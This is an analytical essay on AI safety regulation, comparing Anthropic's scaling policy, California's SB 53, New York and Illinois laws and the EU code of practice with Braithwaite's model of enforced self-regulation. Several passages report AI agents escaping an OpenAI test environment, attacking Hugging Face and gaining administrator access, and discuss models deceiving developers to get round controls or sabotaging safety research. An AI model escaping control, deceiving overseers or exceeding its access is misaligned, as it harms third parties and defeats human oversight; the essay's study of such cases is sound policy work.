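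Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the decision. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, so reaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. The strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the level of security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

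Its main argument was that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay such a model if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that the catastrophic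 risks are contained. In that case, the delay lasts until Anthropic matches them.

If two developers that have adopted these terms are equally close to building such a model and neither has adequate safeguards, both may go ahead, although each might have preferred that both wait. Neither is clearly ahead, so neither has to delay for that reason, and neither has to match the other, because neither can show that its own risks are contained. Anthropic recognises the problem and wrote that the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe and whether that case is adequate. This is close to what Braithwaite called ratification.

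Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably. His defence makes it harder to accuse the company of deceiving anyone who read the whole policy. But by his account, the promise to pause was never binding in the circumstances where keeping it would have been hardest.

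Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Critics could also point out that Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. The company wrote in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

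*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic still faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. Basu reported that in September the company had warned prospective investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

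At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. The delay is evidence against the claim that the company will never let safety interfere with business. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the delay may cost the company less than it feared. However, the market's reaction to one short delay is weak evidence of how it would react to a long one. Anthropic also decided how long to wait, and will decide whether its safeguards are good enough. An outsider cannot check such a decision against a rule, or predict whether the company would delay again if a competitor were about to overtake it.

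### The first attempts at compulsion

Some researchers argued from the start that voluntary codes would not be enough. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called self-regulation "an important first step" but said it was unlikely to provide sufficient protection. The paper's 24 listed contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all endorsed every claim.

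Their case rests on three features of the technology. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may release a model without knowing what it can do. Developers struggle to prevent misuse once many people have access to a model. Models can also spread quickly, through theft or because a developer publishes the weights, and nobody can then recall them, even if the developer is later penalized.

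Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted government to act before a model's release as well as after it. They proposed safety standards that developers, officials and others would write together, and duties to register and report so that regulators could see what developers were doing. To enforce these rules, they considered a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations, or requiring developers to get a licence before deploying a powerful model and perhaps before training one. Common standards would make this closer to co-regulation than to Braithwaite's model. Anderljung and colleagues also acknowledged the risk of overregulation and were unsure which models the rules should cover.

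California came close to compelling developers to write their own rules in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would have had to follow the protocol as written, publish a version with sensitive details removed, send a copy to the state's attorney general and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

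The bill thus contained several of Braithwaite's elements. It required developers to write a safety protocol. It also set a minimum standard by requiring them to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the law. But no official had to approve a protocol before training began. An early draft would have created a state office to oversee developers, but the legislature removed the office before passing the bill. A developer could therefore have written a weak protocol and followed it, and the courts might have had to decide whether its care was reasonable only after a disaster. Each side could then have found an expert to support it, as in disputes over "true and fair" accounts.

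OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after the legislature made some of them, concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers should have safety protocols. But he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not they involved critical decisions or sensitive data.

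Newsom's first objection supports covering more models, and his second supports covering fewer uses. The two are consistent because he wanted rules based on the risk of each use, not the size of the model. But a developer cannot know every use of a general-purpose model before training it, and the biological threshold in the developers' own frameworks is based on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. The cost threshold also had a practical justification because, like Braithwaite's exemption for small firms, it limited the duty to companies that could afford to carry it out.

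## California's law: developers must follow the safety framework they write

On 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer breaks it. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener's office traced the bill to the recommendations and "trust, but verify" approach of experts whom Newsom had convened. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, which lost provisions on safety and liability.

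### Who must write a framework

The California Legislature, in *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), limited the duty to developers of the largest models. It defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ calculations a second and running nonstop, would take nearly four months to reach that total. The developer of such a model must write a framework only if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

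Revenue is fairly easy to check, but a company that has raised billions from investors and sold very little would fall below the limit. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties under SB 53. They must still publish basic information about new models, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Braithwaite proposed excusing small firms from having a compliance group and sending government inspectors to them instead, but SB 53 provides no inspectors for smaller developers.

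The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A developer can therefore leave out smaller harms, such as a model helping a gang steal $10 million.

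### What the framework must contain

The developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects. Several come straight from the voluntary frameworks: the thresholds for dangerous abilities, the safeguards for models that might be dangerous, and the company's review of both before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself. The developer must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights, responds to serious incidents and makes sure staff carry all this out. Finally, it must describe how it takes account of national and international standards and accepted industry practice, when it updates the framework, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets round the company's controls.

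The law specifies ten subjects that a framework must cover, but not how strict the developer has to be. A developer could write that it will treat a model as dangerous only if the model can design an entirely new pathogen and guide a novice through every step of making it, that it will invite outside testers when its chief executive thinks they would be useful, and that the chief executive will choose the safeguards. If it treated the other subjects in the same way, it would have described its approach to all ten. Yet it could, without breaking its framework, release a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen. The legislature was open about this limit. It said it intended to "create more transparency", and it acknowledged that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

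A developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. It doesn't need permission to make changes, so it can still drop a commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause. The legal duty also covers only the framework. A cautious company could put modest commitments there and keep its more ambitious ones in a separate voluntary policy, where breaking them would harm only its reputation.

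When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Outsiders can compare these reports with the framework, but they see only what the developer chose to summarise.

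### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles disasters of all kinds, receives most of the reports that developers do not publish. A large developer sends it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, normally every three months. Any frontier developer must tell the office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. From January 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual summary of the incidents.

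SB 53 does not include Braithwaite's duty to report overruled advice, but it protects some employees who choose to report. Suppose the head of biological testing at a developer recommends delaying a model, and the chief executive releases it anyway. Under Braithwaite's scheme, a director of compliance who was overruled in this way and failed to tell the agency would commit a crime. Under SB 53, the head of testing may choose whether to tell the state's attorney general, and the company may not retaliate for a report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the company dismisses the employee, and the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

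Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and give the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation. They must share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused. They need not send these reports to the state.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer on a product team who happened to discover a danger would probably not qualify. The engineer would still have the general right of Californian employees to report violations of law, including a breach of the framework. But that right would not help with a danger that involved no violation, and a weak framework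 leaves more such dangers.

A large developer, with revenue above $500 million, violates SB 53 if it fails to publish a framework, fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement about its compliance or does not comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Braithwaite wanted a heavier penalty for having no rules than for breaking them, but SB 53 sets the same maximum for both.

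| Element of Braithwaite's model | In SB 53? | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to write | Yes | Large frontier developers must write a framework |
| Legislated minimum | Mostly no | Ten subjects to cover, but no required level of safety |
| Public comment | No | The public can read a framework only after the developer has adopted it |
| Approval | No | No official accepts or returns a framework |
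| Internal compliance group | Mostly no | The developer describes its internal governance, but need not have independent inspectors |
| Duty to report overruled advice | No | Some employees may report dangers and have protection if they do |
| Government audit and spot inspection | No | The state receives incident reports and summaries that the developer writes |
| Punishment for breaking one's own rules | Yes | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

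SB 53 thus has the first and last of Braithwaite's eight elements but little of the six between them. It most clearly lacks a legislated minimum and approval of the framework, so a developer can lower its legal risk by keeping its framework vague.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first dispute over whether a developer had broken its framework came in February 2026, a little over a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might be capable enough to help cause significant harm through hacking.

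Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required. These safeguards were meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do, rather than to guard against criminals who might use it.

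Both sides accepted the "high" rating, but The Midas Project thought it was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI argued that it had to apply them only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The safety report it published with the model used those words. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it.

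| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the safeguards are necessary | The model has high cybersecurity ability | The model has high cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy |
| Whether GPT-5.3-Codex qualified | Yes, by OpenAI's own rating | No, by OpenAI's substitute tests and its experts' judgement |
| Result | OpenAI broke its framework | OpenAI complied |

OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can hack but cannot stay on task for long has less opportunity to work against its developer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the documents were ambiguous and accused OpenAI of using ambiguity as an excuse for neither following its plan nor updating it before the release.

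Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, its compliance depended on the model's long-range autonomy, for which it acknowledged having no definitive test. It relied on other tests as substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A court would therefore have to interpret the rule and might then have to choose between experts on whether the model met it, much as in a trial over "true and fair" accounts.

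The ambiguity might help OpenAI more against a charge of making a false statement about compliance than against a charge of breaking its framework. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such excuse for breaking the framework. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI could have broken the law even if it sincerely believed it had complied.

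OpenAI could also have avoided most of the dispute by rewriting the sentence before releasing the model. It would have had to publish the new wording and a justification within 30 days, but not to persuade anyone that the justification was good. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, which it can change as needed, and not to break the plan or lie about it.

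Under Braithwaite's model, an official would have read the framework before it took effect and could have asked whether a "high" rating was enough on its own to require the safeguards. If OpenAI had said yes, it would have had to apply them to GPT-5.3-Codex. If it had said no, the official could have told it to write the second condition into the text and explain how it would measure autonomy. If there was no good test, the official might have refused the condition. Approval would probably have settled what the rule meant, though not whether a particular model met it. Officials can also miss an ambiguity, as the approval of BP's spill plan suggests. But only a few companies have to write frameworks under SB 53, so the state could read each one closely.

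The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint since. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53's penalty provision, so the Midas Project cannot. Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism would have allowed a group like it to sue.

### The models that left their test environment

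In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks on a computer, left an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. According to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental models took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. Bonta alleged that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards when experimenting with its models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

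Other incidents came to light afterwards. Bonta listed attacks on databases of widely used code, on informational websites, and on foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access. Bonta said OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure.

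None of these three companies' disclosures resulted from SB 53, according to Constantin. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state considered the Hugging Face attack below the law's reporting threshold. This is because developers have to report only critical safety incidents, which the law defines as four kinds of event.

| Event a developer must report | The Hugging Face attack |
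|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk results in actual harm | Damage far below the law's threshold for catastrophe |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Uncertain |

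The deception provision is the hardest to rule out. The agents got round OpenAI's controls, but a developer has to report this only if the model used deceptive techniques against the developer and the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer judges this first, and if it decides the provision does not apply, the state may never learn of the incident.

A regulator has most to learn from a loss of control that injures nobody, because the developer can still fix the problem before someone is hurt. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report such an event unless it also involves deception. The law may require them to discuss the general risk, since their frameworks and regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services cover catastrophic risk from internal use. But a developer could accurately summarize its risk assessment without describing a particular loss of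 control.

The reporting threshold does not determine whether OpenAI broke its framework, which would be a violation even if nobody was hurt. Bonta alleged that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but he did not specify in the complaint's introduction whether those policies were part of the framework. If they were, the state may have grounds for a penalty under SB 53. If they were only in other documents, OpenAI could have ignored its most relevant promises without breaking its framework.

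### The amendments and the lawsuit

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law, which the company had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reported that OpenAI wanted developers to watch these models for signs that they might breach another organisation's security and expose its private data. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, to stop models from getting round a company's internal controls.

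The proposal would have dealt with the Hugging Face attack more directly than the existing law, because it did not depend on injury. But its definition of a serious incident was too narrow to include an agent taking over OpenAI's own servers, since no third party would be involved, even though such an agent might be able to interfere with the systems that monitor it.

OpenAI asked for the amendments late in the year. *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that legislators finished their work within two weeks of the request. It is unclear whether they considered the amendments, and nothing indicates that they passed them. Pho reported that Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted the original, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

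Bonta acted under laws other than SB 53. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reported that Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. Cheng (2026), in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*, reported that on 30 September Bonta described the work as "all hands on deck". Bonta filed the lawsuit on 16 November. Its first page cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute. Both are much older than SB 53 and apply to businesses of every kind.

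Bonta accused OpenAI of obstructing the investigation as well as endangering the public. He alleged that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These are allegations, and a company facing a lawsuit may have legitimate reasons to dispute how much it must hand over. But if they are accurate, California struggled to get basic facts from a developer even after a public incident. With a subpoena, the company searches its own records, whereas Braithwaite's inspectors could have visited the test environment and asked to see how it worked, before or after an attack.

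Which of Braithwaite's other elements would have helped depends on what went wrong inside OpenAI. If staff noticed the escapes but managers ignored them, a duty to report overruled advice could have alerted the state weeks before the attack. If nobody noticed, only an audit of OpenAI's monitoring might have revealed the weakness. Such an audit would have to examine software as well as people. METR and similar groups testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain the models through written instructions (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

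### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports as the main tools in all three. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thought the three laws looked intentionally coordinated.

New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, gives the state a larger role in oversight than California's does. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the law would create an office to oversee large developers within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A specialised office is more likely than an emergency service to develop the knowledge needed to question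 a framework, though it would not approve frameworks.

California requires developers only to describe their approach to using outside evaluators. Illinois went further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne reported that no other American jurisdiction required such audits.

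| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Main difference in oversight | Reports to the emergency services office; attorney general can sue | Dedicated office in the financial regulator | Independent auditor examines safety practices |

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared such auditors to financial accounting firms in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The comparison suggests what could go wrong. AI auditors have few agreed tests, whereas accounting firms have professional standards and a great deal of practice. An audit firm that depends on a handful of developers for its income may also hesitate to criticise them. And an auditor can truthfully report that a developer followed a weak framework. Audits can detect breaches of a framework,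 but making the framework stricter requires a minimum standard or an approval stage.

Illinois's law may still help California, because the three laws are aimed at much the same companies and an audit for one state could uncover problems that concern all of them. The same approach could spread further. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. It also noted that the federal government had actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

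### The case for disclosure first

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defended California's decision to begin with disclosure. AI changes so quickly that a government acting too early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting developers, who have much of the expertise, choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules.

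This is a serious argument against adding approval immediately. Nobody has a reliable test for some of the thresholds in developers' frameworks, and an agency that approved them without understanding them might only make them seem more credible. German supervisors examined banks' loan models for years and still missed the bias in how banks used them. An AI agency would start with less experience and a subject that changes faster.

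Disclosure has also had some effect. The Midas Project could make its complaint within about a week of GPT-5.3-Codex's release because OpenAI had published both the framework and the safety report. Before SB 53, a company could answer such a complaint by saying that its policy was voluntary, but OpenAI had to argue that it had complied with the law.

But the 2026 escapes are evidence that disclosure misses important problems. OpenAI's published documents did not reveal that agents were leaving its test environment, and the company says it did not know until a victim told it. A developer cannot disclose a failure it has not noticed. A less honest developer can also describe its tests selectively, and an outsider who reads only the summary would struggle to tell.

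The Carnegie report's phrase "trust but verify" describes California's aim better than its law. Ziosi and the other authors wrote that the approach empowers government bodies to check what the industry claims. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general sue, both of which can expose a false claim. But it gives no official a routine power to inspect a developer's tests, and it does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand the full assessment behind a summary. The authors accepted that California still had to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure developers reported enough about serious incidents, and they did not think SB 53 should be the last law on the subject.

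The state's expertise is growing, though it comes from a small community. The report disclosed that, by the time it appeared, one of its writers had moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. An office that hires people who understand frameworks can judge them better, but staff who expect to work for a developer next may be slower to challenge one.

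Critics and defenders of SB 53 agree that later laws should be stricter if the evidence calls for it, but they disagree about whether the present law can produce that evidence. If developers choose what to test, decide which incidents count and write the summaries, legislators will learn most from the companies that are already candid. The study of American factories that had promised to police themselves found that they were more likely to do so when regulators watched them closely. If the same holds for AI developers, inspection would both check the evidence they disclose and make them more likely to follow their published frameworks.

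## The European Union's code of practice and its enforcement

European Union officials have stronger powers over AI developers than Californian officials do. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand a developer's documents, test its models and have a model withdrawn from sale. It does most of this work through its AI Office. But each developer still writes its own safety framework, and no official has to approve it.

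### Two layers of rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. European Commission guidance confirms that this includes companies headquartered elsewhere. The heaviest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm to health, security or society. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

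The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it adequately against theft and attack. These duties take up less than a page. Like the duty to keep "true and fair" accounts, they apply to everyone but leave much room for argument about what counts as adequate.

The details are in a code that the Commission published on 10 July 2025, whose safety and security chapter covers dangerous models. A company that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, but signing doesn't give it immunity. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) warns that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety and security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers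 to test and secure their models.

This first layer is co-regulation. Developers helped to write a single code for the whole industry, and the Commission and a board of member states' representatives accepted it as adequate in August 2025. The second layer is closer to Braithwaite's model, because the chapter requires each signatory to write its own safety framework and a separate report on each AI model.

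Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies may show compliance by other appropriate methods. A company with a systemic-risk model that does so must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that such a company compare its measures with those in the code, and say that it may receive more requests for information. It can therefore avoid the code's wording but may still produce many of the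 same documents.

### Who wrote the code

Drafting of the code began in the autumn of 2024. Independent experts wrote the text, and nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, campaign groups and public authorities took part. Participants had about two weeks to comment on the first draft. The safety chapter lists nine chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The vice-chairs also included Markus Anderljung, who had argued in 2023 that self-regulation would not be enough, and Marta Ziosi, who later defended California's decision to begin with disclosure.

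In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, alleged that developers had privileged access. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants relied on written comments and large online meetings.

Critics could also point out that the first draft included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The final chapter lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is now only an example that companies draw on when they identify other risks. Lobbying may explain this change, but there is also a legal explanation. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can also discriminate.

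Defenders can reply that the Act provides for developers to help draw up codes, with civil society and academics in a supporting role, so any advantage developers had came partly from the legislature. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that the companies did not get everything they wanted. Having officials write the rules alone would not necessarily have stopped companies from influencing them, as American drug manufacturers' influence on government rules showed.

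A more serious form of the charge concerns what companies decide after signing the code. Martino Lena (2026) argued in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it must use to enforce the rules, because developers partly decide for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. Whether this objection holds depends on what the code requires companies to put in their frameworks.

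### From a company's draft to the AI Office

A developer training a model that will pass the Act's threshold must notify the Commission. It must then finish its framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before it releases the model.

The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces risk, and when it will run quick tests during a model's development. It must define tiers of risk and set out the safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when the company's models will reach the next tier, explain whether anyone outside the company, including governments, can influence a decision to go ahead, and name who is responsible for what.

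The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the company's model has not yet reached. In an invented example, a model would reach a tier when novices working with it complete a set of laboratory tasks twice as often as novices without it. "Meaningful" help with a biological weapon would not be measurable by itself. The company may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests. Anthropic, a signatory, had already dropped such a margin from its own policy. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, so it does not solve the problem of how to calculate one.

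The code's demands are much stricter than those of California's SB 53. SB 53 would let a developer consider only the risk of a model that can design an entirely new pathogen. The code would require the developer to justify that choice, and the AI Office could object that the code's definition of biological risk includes making it significantly easier for malicious people to get any biological weapon. But the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, because the code requires it to explain its decision without setting a limit on the risk.

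| Document | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|
| Framework, or a change to it | Within five business days of the company's confirming it |
| Report on a new model | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Updated report on one of the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
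| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Samwald and colleagues define a confirmed framework as one that has received the approvals required by "the applicable governance procedures", which in practice are the company's own. Confirmation therefore differs from approval in Braithwaite's model, which comes from the regulator. The chapter includes no step in which the Office accepts a framework or sends it back before the company uses it. If a company confirms its framework exactly two weeks before releasing a model and takes all five business days to share it, the Office has a week to read it before the release. The full report could reach the Office three weeks after the public has begun using the model.

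The Office therefore assesses frameworks without approving them, which leaves the developer with the risk of a bad rule. In Braithwaite's scheme, a company that follows its approved rules stays within the law. An EU developer lacks this protection because the Office can read its framework, raise no objection, and decide a year later that it never met the Act's requirements. A cautious company might respond by writing stricter rules, while a less cautious one might write vague rules so that the Office has little to measure it against.

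The Office sees far more than Californian officials do. It receives the framework without redactions, whereas the public gets at most a summary. The report on each model must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and identify conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also contain all the test results relevant to understanding those risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An expert who reads the samples might notice a badly designed test that a summary could hide.

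Companies can still rewrite their frameworks, though they must record what they changed and why. They must also keep the frameworks at the "state of the art", so a developer that dropped a commitment its competitors kept might break the code. This protection is weaker if all the developers drop the commitment together. The code defines best practice as what developers of these models accept as best. The state of the art has to go beyond that, but the companies do much of the research that determines it.

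Writing all this from scratch is a lot of work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model text for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the code. Braithwaite expected companies to copy from such models. The code also lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports. OpenAI instead set out in July 2026 how its existing practices matched the code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

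### Four jobs inside the company

Where Braithwaite wanted a single compliance group, the code divides responsibility for risk into four roles.

| Role | Who might have it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Head of research or head of product | Manage the risks that their own work creates, and respond to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer | Help with and check risk management, including by assessing risks |
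| Assurance | Head of internal audit | Tell the board whether the whole system is adequate |
| Oversight | A committee of the board | Supervise the other three |

The chief risk officer must not also be in charge of research or products. This is essentially Braithwaite's rule that a quality inspector should not be responsible for output. The head of internal audit provides a second check. The code also requires the company to give all four roles suitable staff, money, information and computing power. As written, the code separates these jobs better than Anthropic's policy does.

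The separation is less firm than it appears in the table. A company that adopts exactly this arrangement is presumed to have met the requirement, but it may divide the work differently if that suits its structure. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that this part of the commitment most needed clarification.

A larger difference from Braithwaite's model is that the code does not require anyone to tell the AI Office if the chief executive overrules the chief risk officer and releases a model, although the officer can tell the board. The company's report has to describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, but it does not specifically have to mention the officer's objection. The Office could discover the objection by requesting the company's records of key decisions, if it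 had some reason to ask for them.

An employee may report the matter voluntarily, and EU law protects whistleblowers. The code lists not retaliating against them only as one example of a healthy attitude to risk.

### The regime against Braithwaite's eight elements

| Element | In the EU regime? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to write | Mostly yes | Signatories must write a framework; others must show that they comply in another way |
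| Legislated minimum | Partly | Four compulsory risks, measurable tiers and state-of-the-art methods, but the company decides what risk is acceptable |
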